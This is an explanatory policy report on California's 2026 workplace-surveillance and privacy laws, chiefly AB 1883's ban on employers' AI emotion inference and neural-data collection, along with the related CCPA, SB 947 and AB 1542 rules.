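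The Senate may have made the ban more vulnerable to a federal law against state AI regulation by limiting it to tools that use AI, since the earlier version was easier to describe as an ordinary workplace rule. Whether such a federal law would block the ban would depend on how Congress defined the state laws it covered and whether it made an exception for employment.

Trucking companies could separately argue that AB 1883 conflicts with a federal law that prevents states from enforcing rules related to their prices, routes or services. The California Trucking Association, which opposed AB 1883, used that argument against the state's test for who counts as an independent contractor. A federal appeals court rejected it in 2021, largely because the test applied to employers in general. AB 1883 also applies to employers in general, so the argument would probably fail again.

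Some cities with their own charters might object that the state can't tell them how to manage their staff, because California's constitution gives such cities control over municipal affairs. AB 1883 declares workplace surveillance a statewide concern so that it can bind these cities, but a court would decide for itself whether that is true.

An employer could also argue that the ban is too vague because it doesn't define "emotional state" or clearly explain the safety clause. Courts rarely strike down civil business rules for vagueness and would be more likely to interpret the unclear terms in an individual case. AB 1883 doesn't require the Labor Commissioner to issue regulations that would clarify them sooner.

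## How the workplace bill was narrowed and the arguments on each side

Supporters of AB 1883 accepted many of its gaps to get it passed. They had failed to pass two other bills in 2025, and in 2026 they gave up most of what they first asked for.

### The failed bills of 2025

Bryan's AB 1221 would have required employers to give workers written notice at least 30 days before introducing a surveillance tool. It would also have banned tools with facial, gait or emotion recognition and restricted the sale and disclosure of workers' data. *AB 1221* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opened with an argument against trading privacy for work. The committee's staff reused that argument for AB 1883 a year later. AB 1221 died on the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file.

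SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney of Stockton, got further. It dealt with automated decision systems, which produce scores or recommendations that employers use in decisions about workers. CalMatters reported that McNerney included brain data because "that's the most personal thing you have, your brain". He hoped to stop employers from predicting a worker's behavior from neural data and punishing the worker for it. Lawmakers removed the references to neural data from the bill to win enough votes.

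Newsom vetoed it anyway. According to CalMatters' bill history, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" and wrote that the bill didn't address the specific ways employers misuse the technology.

AB 1883 is consistent with that criticism, since it requires no notices and bans specific uses. No committee analysis cites the veto as the reason for this design, but Bryan had already dropped AB 1221's notice requirement when he introduced AB 1883. Notice requirements went into AB 1898, which failed, and provisions on automated decisions went into McNerney's SB 947.

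### Four versions of AB 1883

The table compares the bill at four points. "Protected activity" means things the law entitles workers to do, such as organizing a union. "Deactivate" means to cut off workers' access to the app they use to get work.

| Subject | February 12 | May 18 | July 2 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Ban, except to unlock devices or areas | Ban on inferences for firing, deactivation or discipline | No rule | No rule |
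| Gait | Ban on gait recognition | Ban on inferences from gait | No rule | No rule |
| Protected traits, such as religion or disability | Ban on inferring them | Same | No rule | No rule |
| Union and other protected activity | Ban on identifying, profiling or inferring it | Ban on inferring it | No rule | No rule |
| Emotion | Ban on AI that infers it from biometric data | Ban on inferring it with any tool | Ban on AI tools capable of inferring it | Ban on using AI tools to infer it |
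| Neural data | Ban on tools that collect it | Ban on collecting it with any tool | Ban on AI tools capable of collecting it | Ban on using AI tools to collect it |
| Independent contractors | Included | Included | Included | Not included |
| Must the tool use AI? | Only for emotion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safety wording | None | Allows safety tools, but not AI inferences from emotions or neural data | Unclear whether safety tools may do what the ban forbids | Same as July 2 |

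The largest cut came in the Senate. At the privacy committee's hearing on June 29, Bryan accepted amendments that the committee's staff said would "dramatically narrow the bill". The labor committee was due to hear the bill two days later, too soon for the privacy committee to process the amendments, so the labor committee adopted them.

The amendments also removed a ban on using surveillance to break labor, safety or civil rights laws. Workers lost relatively little from that change, because breaking those laws was already illegal. Losing the rules on protected traits and union activity mattered more. Other laws forbid employers to fire workers for organizing, but the deleted rule would have stopped employers from using surveillance to identify workers likely to organize.

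Lawmakers also went back and forth on whether to ban equipment or conduct. Suppose an office camera comes with emotion recognition software that nobody uses. The February version would have banned the camera because it "incorporates" the technology. The April 13 amendments banned practices instead, which would have allowed the camera. The July version covered any AI tool "capable of" recognizing emotions, so it would have banned the camera again. Since August 21, the ban has depended on what the employer uses the tool for.

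The exemption for aircraft and defense work first appeared on May 18. Opponents had not asked for it in any of the letters the committees quoted.

In 2025 lawmakers removed neural data from SB 7 to save the bill, but in 2026 neural data was one of only two subjects left in AB 1883's ban. It may have stayed because few employers owned brain sensors and so had little to lose. In the opponents' letters, employers listed many cameras, vehicle systems and other tools that they wanted to keep, but nobody defended brain sensors in the passages the committees quoted.

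### What employers objected to

By August 24, Senate staff had listed 55 organizations against the bill and 38 for it. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, the League of California Cities, the California Grocers Association, the California Hospital Association and the Wine Institute. The supporters were mostly unions, along with groups such as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the California Employment Lawyers Association.

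Most of the specific examples came from a coalition of businesses and a coalition of local governments. The committee analyses quote no examples specific to a vineyard or a hospital ward. They seldom connect an amendment to a particular letter, so the table matches amendments to letters by subject.

| Objection | Relevant amendment | Did it solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| A security camera can't turn itself off when workers strike or meet to organize | April 13: "identifies" deleted; July 2: rule on protected activity deleted | Yes |
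| Staff surveys and affinity groups reveal religion, health or veteran status | July 2: rule on protected traits deleted | Yes |
| Employers need to know who is in a building during an emergency | May 18: facial recognition rule narrowed; July 2: rule deleted | Yes |
| Warehouses study how employees walk to plan layouts and jobs | July 2: gait rule deleted | Yes |
| ID badges, GPS trackers and Slack collect data about staff | April 13: ban on practices replaces ban on tools; July 2: AI requirement added | Largely |
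| Contractors aren't employees | August 13: contractors removed | Yes |
| Vehicle systems detect unsafe driving | April 13: safety clause added; July 2: clause reworded | Mostly |
| Cameras detect theft or suspicious people | July 2: facial recognition and gait rules deleted | Mostly |
| Software flags bad conduct toward customers | August 21: ban made to depend on use | Only in part |
| Public agencies shouldn't be subject to the bill | None | No |

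The local governments accepted the bill's aims, but their main complaint in April was that a court might read "identify" or "infer" broadly enough to ban tools that collect information passively. The privacy committee's staff replied in their April 16 analysis that the April 13 amendments seemed to address many of the governments' concerns because employers could keep their surveillance technology and would lose only certain uses of it.

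The staff were less patient with the local governments' remark that some of the technologies "conjure images from science fiction". They called it inaccurate and pointed to products already on the market. One was from Affectiva, an MIT Media Lab spinoff, which advertises software that analyzes facial expressions alongside brain activity, eye movements and heart rate. Such advertising shows that employers can buy these tools, but not how many have done so or whether the tools work.

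Some of the opposition's claims overstated the bill even as it stood at the time. On April 17 the California Farm Bureau's *Numerous Bills Restricting Common Workplace Technologies Advance* (2026) described AB 1883 as severely restraining "productivity monitoring technology or worksite access monitoring". The version of the bill published four days earlier had no general ban on measuring productivity, and it expressly allowed facial recognition for opening secured areas.

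Safe driving is one of the three business examples that survived the amendments. Most safe-driving systems measure speed, braking, lane position or where the driver is looking. None of these is an emotion, so AB 1883 does not restrict such systems. A system that tried to detect road rage would infer anger, so its owner would have to rely on the disputed safety clause.

Theft is harder to fit under that clause, because protecting merchandise isn't obviously a matter of safety. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff gave the example of an AI security camera that can detect a person's unease, and the Assembly's floor analysis of the May version repeated that example. Using such a camera to look for nervous employees would probably still violate the final text. But a store could use a camera that detects when somebody pockets an item or enters a locked stockroom, which is better evidence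 of theft than nervousness.

The amendments did least to address the objection about employees' conduct toward customers. Software can flag an insult or a threat from the words alone, but flagging an "angry tone" means inferring an emotion. Employers who want software that flags tone have a legitimate complaint, though the difficulty of judging emotions from voices is a good reason not to discipline anyone on that basis.

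As an alternative to banning the tools, the business coalition suggested that there could be "guardrails" on how employers use them and on when employers may rely on them to punish a worker. Under such a rule, a trucking company could monitor its drivers' fatigue with headbands but couldn't fire anyone over the scores. This would address the later use of safety data in management decisions more directly than AB 1883 does. But fired drivers would have to prove why the company fired them, and the rule wouldn't help workers who censor their own thoughts because they know a device is recording them.

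Public employers argued that they didn't need a law prompted by complaints about private companies, because their staff can already bargain collectively and most can't be dismissed without due process. Fresno County added that the bill could make it harder to respond to threats of workplace violence. Lawmakers kept public agencies in the bill and named more of them as it progressed. The argument about existing protections has some merit for dismissals, but due process after a dismissal doesn't stop an agency from collecting brain data beforehand.

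The cuts didn't end the opposition. At the end of August, with the bill on its way to the governor, the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* still listed the association as opposed through a coalition. The California Trucking Association and the Farm Bureau were on a Senate committee's list of opponents on July 1 but not on the August 24 list. They may have dropped their opposition or just not sent another letter.

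### The case for acting before harm occurs

Bryan wanted rules in place before employers adopted the technology widely. Damianos of the Neurorights Foundation made the same argument, telling CalMatters there was "an urgent need to act now", before access to brain data without consent became normal and people lost jobs or paid more for insurance because of it.

The Assembly privacy committee's staff were concerned that cheap sensors and AI remove a historical limit on how much employers can watch their workers. Employers have long wanted to do this. In 1855 the agency that became Pinkerton began supplying detectives to watch workers, and Henry Ford timed his workers' movements with a stopwatch. For most of that history, employers had to pay people to do the watching, which limited how much they could see.

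The unions added that the tools make mistakes, which may affect some groups more than others. Software trained on one group's speech could label another group's ordinary speech "aggressive", and a worker would have trouble challenging a score that nobody can explain. Bryan's office argued that workers in warehouses, grocery stores, hotels and transportation face some of the most invasive monitoring.

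There is evidence that monitoring can do harm even when it works. The Senate privacy committee's staff cited Cornell University research in which people monitored by AI complained more, got less done and were more inclined to quit than people overseen by humans. The effect was weaker when people believed the technology was there to help them improve. The staff also cited the federal Government Accountability Office, which reported that surveillance can increase stress and discourage workers from organizing. Neither finding is specifically about brain sensors, but workers would probably mind those at least as much as cameras.

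The supporters' most detailed examples, however, concern practices that the final bill doesn't ban. Amazon warehouse workers told federal labor officials that the company tracked every minute they spent off task, including trips to the bathroom, and could fire someone for 120 such minutes in a day. Bryan's office described how Whole Foods mapped stores at risk of unionizing and how Google alerted managers to planned meetings of 100 or more employees. The labor federation cited an Uber Eats driver who lost access to the app when facial recognition failed to identify them.

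AB 1883 wouldn't stop any of this. Of the workplace examples that supporters described in detail, the Verint software that assessed call center workers' voices most clearly matches the final text.

Lawmakers could easily have missed that the bill had been narrowed. The Senate's August 24 floor analysis still quoted Bryan as saying that the bill would stop employers from inferring a worker's health, immigration status or likelihood of joining a union, and the unions as saying that it banned gait recognition. The Senate had removed those provisions more than seven weeks earlier, and the analysis correctly listed only the two remaining bans. The Assembly's last analysis dropped the outdated sentence from Bryan's statement.

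### The European ban on inferring emotions

The European Union had already adopted a similar rule. Article 5(1)(f) of its AI Act prohibits AI systems used "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except those intended "for medical or safety reasons". The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and authorities have been able to fine violators since that August.

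The European ban is broader than AB 1883. It applies to companies that sell a system for a banned purpose as well as to employers who use one, and it also protects students. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which aren't binding on courts, extend it to job applicants, whom AB 1883 leaves out. The maximum fine for a company is generally €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, compared with $500 per violation in California.

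California's ban on inferring emotions may be broader than the European ban in one respect. The European Commission reads the European ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat, so software that infers an employee's mood from the text of emails falls outside it. AB 1883 began with a similar limit, but the April amendments removed it.

The Commission also answered two questions that California left open. A call center may use AI to detect a customer's anger, because the ban is meant to protect employees. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the exception to look for thieves. The exception doesn't cover general monitoring of employees' stress either.

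California added a separate ban on collecting neural data, which Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act doesn't have. A company in Germany that recorded its drivers' brain waves with a headband only to detect fatigue wouldn't violate the article, since the AI Act doesn't treat fatigue as an emotion. European data protection law would still restrict what the company could do. In California, the same headband would be legal only if the safety clause protected it, and that clause is much less clear than the European article.

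### Whether the ban covers too little or too much

The complaint that AB 1883 bans something hardly anyone does is mostly right about neural data. Few Californians have used neurotechnology, and Emotiv described its projects with employers as experiments. SmartCap, the best-documented product, may be legal under the safety clause. The ban on collecting neural data, which starts in January, may therefore stop very little that California employers now do.

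The state's cost estimates also fell after the bill was narrowed in July. In April, Assembly staff expected the state to spend more than $150,000 checking its surveillance tools and replacing some of them, with especially high costs for the prison system. After the July changes, Senate staff listed only minor costs, if any, for state agencies found using tools for banned purposes. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, but Senate staff didn't mention replacing any equipment.

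Low use is also the best argument for the bill's timing, because a ban disrupts employers least before they have bought the devices and built work schedules around them. Waiting would have given lawmakers better evidence about harm, but employers already using brain sensors would then have had a reason to oppose a ban.

The complaint is wrong about emotions. Insurers have already used emotion software on call center staff, so for those workers the law deals with an existing practice.

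A more serious criticism is that lawmakers dropped from the bill the kinds of monitoring that workers are more likely to face. Most employee surveillance does not involve brain waves. Flocks of the labor federation cited a 2023 survey in which three out of four employers used some form of employee surveillance.

The supporters may not have needed to give up so much. The May version, with its rules on union activity and protected traits, passed the Assembly by 52 to 12, well above the 41 votes it needed. The final version got only four more votes there. It passed the Senate with 28 votes, seven more than necessary, but nobody can know how many of those senators would have voted for the May version. Newsom might also have vetoed a broader bill, since he had vetoed SB 7 as too broad less than a year before. A narrow law probably served the unions better than another veto, especially because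 they can ask a later Legislature to extend it.

The opposite complaint, that the law still covers useful tools, is much weaker now than it was in February. Employers can keep their badges, cameras, GPS trackers and facial recognition. They lose software that judges employees' feelings, but in most of their examples they could get the same benefit by measuring what employees do.

The useful tools most at risk include a headset that helps someone with ALS communicate at work and a wristband that replaces a computer mouse. The passages the committees quoted from opponents' letters mentioned neither. Lawmakers spent seven months removing cameras and badges from the bill's scope, while neither side paid much attention to the neural data ban. The unions objected to employers watching workers, so they would probably have raised few objections to an exception for medical and assistive devices.

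## Duties on businesses that may still collect neural data

Companies can still legally collect neural data in several ways under AB 1883. They can sell brain-sensing earbuds to the public, put fatigue headbands on independent contractors, or monitor their own drivers if the safety clause applies. The CCPA governs what they do with the data in each case. SB 947, which Newsom also signed on September 30, restricts how employers use automated scores to discipline and fire people.

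### Who has to comply

The CCPA applies to for-profit companies that do business in California, decide why and how to use residents' personal information, and meet one of three thresholds. The most common is annual revenue above $26.625 million, the figure in Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024). Revenue from outside California counts too, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. A smaller company is covered if it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 residents or households a year, or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. CalPrivacy adjusts the revenue threshold for inflation every two years, so it will probably rise in January 2027.

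Government bodies and many nonprofits aren't businesses under the CCPA. The employment law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) pointed out that SB 947, like AB 1883, covers public and private employers of any size. However, SB 947 applies to the University of California only if the university agrees.

The CCPA protects "consumers", meaning California residents in any role, including employees, job applicants and contractors. The table shows which laws protect the person wearing a sensor.

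| Person wearing the sensor | AB 1883 | CCPA | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of a trucking company with $40 million in revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employee of a trucking company with $5 million in revenue | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Bus driver employed by a public transit district | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent contractor driving for the larger company | No | Yes | No |
| Job applicant at the larger company | No | Yes | No |
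| Customer of a headband maker with $40 million in revenue | No | Yes | No |

A transit district that relied on the safety clause could therefore put brain-monitoring headbands on its bus drivers without giving them any of the CCPA rights that a truck driver at a large company has.

### Notice, purpose and retention

Some CCPA duties apply to all personal information, and others apply to neural data because it is classified as sensitive. The details are in CalPrivacy's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026).

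A business must give people a notice before or when it collects their data, and may not collect the data without one. The notice must list the categories of information, including sensitive ones, and state the purpose of collecting each, whether the business sells or shares it, and how long it intends to keep it. If the business can't give a period, it must explain how it will set one. An employer can hand out the notice on paper, and an earbud maker can link to it in an app.

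Even if a business lists a purpose in its notice, its collection, use and retention of neural data must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to a purpose the person would reasonably expect, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context in which it collected the data. What people expect depends partly on their relationship with the business, the type of data and how clearly the business explained its purpose. In one of CalPrivacy's examples, someone who gives a fingerprint to unlock a device likely expects the company to use it only for that.

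CalPrivacy judges proportionality by considering the minimum data needed for the purpose, the possible harm to people, and any safeguards, such as automatic deletion. A company that needs only a fatigue level to order a rest stop would struggle to justify storing months of raw brain-wave data.

These rules partly fill a gap in AB 1883, which does not separately limit how employers later use safety data. A company that told drivers its headbands were for preventing crashes would probably need each driver's consent before using the scores to set bonuses. Drivers could withdraw that consent, and the new use would still have to be necessary and proportionate. The CCPA also requires consent to be freely given, and it is doubtful that workers consent freely when their employer asks.

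The vendor that stores the readings needs a contract that lists the specific purposes it may use them for and prohibits it from selling them. It may use the data to improve the service it provides, but it can't use one customer's data to perform services for another. Without this contract, giving the vendor the data may count as a sale.

### Access, correction and deletion

People can ask a business for the specific information it holds about them, have errors corrected and request deletion. For a driver, access could include fatigue scores and any brain recordings the company kept. These rights cover all personal information, so they apply to a fatigue score whether or not it counts as neural data.

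The right to delete has covered information that a business collected from a person. SB 923, another law signed in 2026, extends it to information collected about the person from any source, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). Under the usual rule, SB 923 should take effect in January 2027. A company will then find it harder to refuse to delete a driver's score on the grounds that it came from the headband's vendor. But an employer could still refuse some requests, because the CCPA has exceptions to deletion, including one for information a business needs to meet a legal obligation.

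None of these rights lets an employee refuse to wear a brain-monitoring headband. The CCPA generally doesn't require a business to get consent before collecting sensitive information. An employee who has their data deleted may also generate more on the next shift.

### The right to limit use

Because neural data is classed as sensitive, people also have the right to limit how a business uses and discloses it. After receiving a request, the business has 15 business days to stop every use outside a list of permitted purposes. It must pass the request on to its vendors, and it generally has to wait at least 12 months before asking the person to reconsider.

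The permitted purposes include providing a service that an average customer would expect, improving the business's own device and ensuring people's physical safety. Each use must be necessary and proportionate. Customers who buy a sleep headband can't use this right to stop the maker from analyzing their sleep, but they could stop it from using the same recordings to guess their personality. An employee couldn't use the right to stop fatigue alerts that prevent crashes. The safety exception may be narrower than AB 1883's clause, because it covers only physical safety and requires proportionality.

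The right doesn't apply to sensitive information that a business collects or processes "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer". CalPrivacy's example is a website search box for health articles. The site may use what visitors type to find articles, as long as it doesn't draw conclusions about their health.

A BCI that only moves a cursor fits this exclusion well. The software infers where the user wants the cursor to go, but a momentary intention to move left is hardly a characteristic of the person. The maker therefore doesn't have to offer the right to limit, provided its privacy policy states that it uses sensitive data only in this way.

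Even then, the cursor signals keep some protection. The CCPA provides that excluded data "shall be treated as personal information for purposes of all other sections", as reproduced by Proteus Cyber. The maker must still give notice, limit its purposes and answer requests for access and deletion.

It is less clear whether the maker must assess the privacy risks. CalPrivacy's rules require an assessment for processing sensitive personal information, with no exception for data that isn't used to infer characteristics. The maker could reasonably argue that the statute treats its data as ordinary personal information for all other purposes, and that a regulation can't override a statute. However, an assessment costs much less than a dispute with the regulator.

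### Risk assessments

The duty to assess risks took effect on January 1, 2026. Apart from the doubtful cursor case, almost any business use of neural data triggers it, because processing sensitive information is enough. Some uses have additional triggers:

- selling or sharing the data;
- using automated technology to make a significant decision about someone;
- systematically observing employees, applicants or contractors to infer things such as their health, reliability or performance;
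- training certain systems, including emotion recognition.

The rule requiring a risk assessment for observing workers doesn't depend on the sensor. A trucking company that used eyelid cameras instead of headbands would avoid the dispute about AB 1883's safety clause, but it would probably still need a risk assessment.

An employer doesn't need an assessment when it processes an employee's sensitive information solely to provide a reasonable accommodation that the law requires. That should cover a headset that lets an employee with ALS communicate. AB 1883 lacks a similar exception, and CalPrivacy's exception wouldn't protect the employer from that bill.

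The business has to weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits to them, to itself and to the public. It must write a report that covers:

- the specific purpose ("security purposes" is too vague);
- the types of data and the minimum needed;
- how the business will collect the data and how long it will keep it;
- roughly how many people are affected and what they have been told;
- which vendors or other companies receive the data;
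- the planned safeguards;
- whether the business will go ahead, and who approved the assessment.

If an automated system will make significant decisions, the report must also explain its logic and limitations.

The business must also identify benefits and harms, but the rules don't list either among the required contents of the report. CalPrivacy or the Attorney General can require the business to submit the report within 30 days, but might receive one that describes the system in detail without showing how the business weighed the system's risks. The stated goal of an assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits, but the business does the weighing itself and doesn't need approval to start processing.

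### Automated decisions

CalPrivacy's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from January 1, 2027. They cover technology that makes a "significant decision" without human involvement. At work, significant decisions include hiring, promotion, pay, the assignment of work, demotion, suspension and termination, but the list omits written warnings.

Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who just clicks "approve" wouldn't qualify, nor would a supervisor who knows only that an output of level 4 is bad. Using a qualified reviewer is probably the easiest way to comply, because the rules on automated decisions then don't apply.

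An employer that uses an automated decision system covered by California's privacy rules has three main duties. Before using the system, it must explain in plain language what the system decides and how. It must let people opt out, unless an exception applies. If someone asks, it must explain the system's logic, the system's output for that person and how the employer used that output. The employer can leave out trade secrets and details that would compromise its ability to keep people safe. According to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, a business that owes people advance notice will also need a risk assessment.

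The exceptions to the opt-out matter a great deal for employers:

| Decision | When the employer can refuse an opt-out |
|---|---|
| Any significant decision | It offers an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision |
| Hiring | It uses the system only to assess ability to do the job, and the system works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate |
| Assigning work or setting pay | It uses the system only for that, and the system works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate |

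Employers can use only the appeal exception for demotion, suspension and termination. The condition that a system must work is also hard for neural sensors to meet, since many programs are much less accurate for people they weren't trained on. An employer that automatically assigned routes by fatigue score would need evidence that the scores were accurate for its own drivers.

Opting out means that a person makes the decision instead. It doesn't stop the employer from collecting the data.

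### Human review of discipline under SB 947

SB 947 applies from July 1, 2027. Its definition of an automated decision system is broader than CalPrivacy's because it includes tools that only assist human decisions. A program that turns brain waves into a fatigue score meets SB 947's definition if a manager uses the score to discipline someone.

Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or fire an employee. If it relies "primarily" (which the law doesn't define) on the system, it must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output for the decision.

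The reviewer can use witness interviews, personnel files or the employee's work, but may also rely on the data that produced the score. This is a serious weakness when the data comes from neural sensors. Rechecking the same EEG might reveal a loose electrode, but it wouldn't help someone whose normal brain waves the program classifies as fatigue.

The employer must give the employee a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must say that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output, and it must name a contact for more information. The employee can then request a "meaningful, objective description" of the worker's own data that the system used. Earlier versions of the bill would have given workers a copy of the most recent 12 months of data, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Employees of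 businesses covered by the CCPA can still get the data itself through an access request under that law.

SB 947 also restores some of the restrictions that AB 1883 lost in the Senate. Employers may not use an automated system to infer protected traits, including disabilities and medical conditions, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. An employer that used fatigue scores to infer which drivers had sleep apnea could therefore break SB 947 even if the headbands were legal.

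A violation carries a $500 civil penalty. Employees can't sue under SB 947 directly. But once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A union contract can waive SB 947 if it does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management in other ways, but the waiver doesn't affect CalPrivacy's rules.

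### Dates

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | Businesses must assess risks before starting a new use of neural data |
| January 1, 2027 | AB 1883 and CalPrivacy's rules on automated decisions apply |
| July 1, 2027 | SB 947 applies |
| December 31, 2027 | Deadline to assess uses that began before 2026 and are still going on |
| April 1, 2028 | Deadline to send CalPrivacy information on assessments from 2026 and 2027 |

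### A trucking company from start to finish

Suppose a trucking company with $40 million in revenue gives 150 employed drivers headbands that use AI to detect fatigue in March 2027. The company relies on the broad reading of the safety clause, and suppose the courts accept that reading. In October, it wants to suspend a driver after an alert.

The company completes its risk assessment before the first shift. "Safety" is too vague a purpose, so the company states that it will detect drowsy drivers and order rest stops. The employees who will run the system must take part in the assessment. The company may also consult drivers or their union but doesn't have to. If the headband's vendor handles the readings under contract, it must supply every fact it has that the assessment needs, which should include any known false-alarm rate.

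If the company plans to discipline drivers over alerts, the CCPA requires its notice to disclose that purpose. But an official could use that disclosure as evidence that the company wasn't using the headbands only "to ensure safety", as AB 1883's clause requires. If the notice leaves discipline out, the company can't easily add it later. The safest plan is to promise in writing that alerts will lead only to warnings and rest.

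A business that collects EEG data from its drivers gives each driver the notice before collection starts, signs a contract with the vendor and sets a short retention period for raw EEG. If software will make significant decisions without human involvement, the drivers also need advance notice of that.

A dispatcher who gets an alert from a driver's headband can call the driver and order a stop, which is a human decision about safety. If software automatically gave the driver's next load to someone else, it would be assigning work, and CalPrivacy's rules on automated decisions would apply. The company would then have to offer an opt-out or qualify for an exception. It might not qualify for the work-assignment exception if it also used the system for discipline.

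In the October alert, the headband shows level 4 for two minutes. The company's best course is to order a rest stop and take no further action. If the driver refuses to stop, the company can discipline the driver for the refusal. The dispatcher would have witnessed it, so the case wouldn't depend on a brain reading.

If the company still wants to suspend the driver over the alert, it may lose the protection of AB 1883's safety clause. It also needs a reviewer who understands the headband's error rate and has the power to drop the case. The reviewer should check whether the truck drifted out of its lane, watch any camera footage and hear the driver's account. If the truck held its lane and the driver answered the dispatcher at once, the reviewer may be unable to corroborate the alert, and SB 947 would then bar the company from using it to suspend the driver. If this had happened before July,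 CalPrivacy's rules would have applied, but not SB 947.

After a suspension, SB 947 requires the company to give the driver written notice if the company relied primarily on the alert. The driver can ask for a description of the data under SB 947 and for the scores and recordings under the CCPA. The driver can also ask the company to correct a wrong score, though proving that an EEG score was wrong would be difficult. The company may not retaliate for any of these requests.

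If the company breaks these rules, the driver can complain to the Labor Commissioner about SB 947 and to CalPrivacy about the CCPA. CalPrivacy must tell the driver in writing what action, if any, it has taken or plans to take. The penalty for a CCPA violation is up to $2,663, over five times AB 1883's maximum, and can be higher if the violation was intentional. But the CCPA lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches, so the driver again depends on officials to act.

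If many drivers complain that the headbands put their privacy at risk, that may count as a material change, and the company would have 45 days to update its risk assessment. By April 1, 2028, one of its executives must attest, under penalty of perjury, that the company carried out the assessments.

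## Whether neural data may be sold

Newsom's veto of AB 1542 left the existing rule in place. A business covered by the CCPA may sell or share an adult's neural data without asking first, unless that person has told it not to.

The CCPA defines both "selling" and "sharing" personal information, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Sensitive personal information* (2026). Selling means passing the information to a third party "for monetary or other valuable consideration", so swapping recordings for free software could count. Sharing means passing it to a third party for advertising that follows people across websites and apps, even if no money changes hands. A vendor that only handles the data for the business under a proper contract isn't a third party. If a business knows that a customer is under 16, it needs permission before selling the customer's data.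 A parent must give that permission if the customer is under 13; otherwise, the customer can give it.

The CCPA's requirement that uses be necessary and proportionate applies to sales too. A headband maker that sold its customers' sleep recordings to an insurer would struggle to argue that the customers expected the sale. But only a public authority could bring a case against the company.

### How a person opts out

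Suppose someone owns a sleep headband that sends recordings to an app. To stop the maker from selling them, and to deal with any it has already sold, the customer has to take several steps:

1. Check the maker's notice or privacy policy to find out whether it sells or shares data.
2. Use the "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information" link on its website, or turn on an opt-out signal in a browser.
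3. Allow up to 15 business days for the maker to stop.
4. Ask data brokers to delete anything they have already bought, through the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform.
5. Repeat the first three steps for every other company that holds the data.

The browser signal saves time, and browsers must offer one from January 2027. But a headband maker can't connect the signal to a customer's recordings unless it recognizes the customer, for example from a login.

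The state's platform sends one request to every registered data broker. Under AB 883, another bill Newsom signed in 2026, brokers must check the platform every 30 days instead of every 45, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. The platform doesn't cover the headband maker's own records, because the maker deals directly with the customer and so isn't acting as a broker.

Opting out can be difficult. The Assembly committee's staff pointed out that people must first find out which businesses have their information, and that the average consumer often doesn't know anyone is collecting it. Owners of brain-sensing headbands at least know who made the device, but they may not know who bought their recordings. Opting out also doesn't require earlier buyers to return the recordings.

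Opting out can also cost money. A business may charge different prices if the difference is reasonably related to the value of the customer's data. For example, a maker could offer a $300 headband for $200 to customers who let it sell their recordings. California law therefore allows the cheap, data-funded devices that Farahany described.

### What policies permit and what companies have done

The best-known evidence on company practices is a 2024 study by the Neurorights Foundation, which reviewed the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies that sold neurotechnology to consumers. The foundation concluded that 29 of the companies appeared to have access to customers' neural data without any meaningful limits. About 20 companies, or two thirds, allowed sharing with third parties.

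Those figures come from policies written before SB 1223 classified neural data as sensitive in California, and some of the companies have probably revised them since. The study also couldn't show how many companies sold data, because a policy that permits disclosure to "third parties" may refer to a payment processor or a cloud host as well as an advertiser, and the CCPA treats those differently.

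Companies also reserve rights they may never use. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Sensitive personal information* (2026) quoted a Mozilla Foundation review in which some car makers' policies covered drivers' sexual activity. Mozilla's lead researcher thought nobody had ever challenged the companies about privacy, "so they just include everything". A neurotechnology startup that copied its policy from another company might also reserve rights it never uses.

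There is evidence that companies have sold location data. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission acted against four companies over such data, including records of visits to medical clinics and places of worship. AB 1542's supporters gave lawmakers no comparable example for brain recordings. The Assembly committee quoted a letter from the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a co-sponsor of the bill, that mentioned neural data once, in a list of everything the CCPA treats as sensitive.

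The case for restricting sales of neural data is mostly about what companies could do later. AI developers are plausible buyers. The Assembly committee's staff expected them to want ever more personal information for training, and programs that interpret nerve signals work better on new people after training on data from thousands of others. A company with a large collection of brain recordings would have data that competitors couldn't easily get elsewhere.

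### What AB 1542 would have banned

The final text on GovBuddy would have barred "a business, service provider, or contractor" from selling sensitive personal information to a third party or sharing it with one, even if the customer consented.

The bill had two express exceptions. The first, which has no bearing on neural data, would have let credit reporting agencies that deal with businesses sell a Social Security number to confirm someone's connection to a company they own. The second covered people who direct a business to disclose their information. The CCPA already excludes such disclosures from its definitions of selling and sharing, and Ward agreed in June to have the bill refer to that exclusion.

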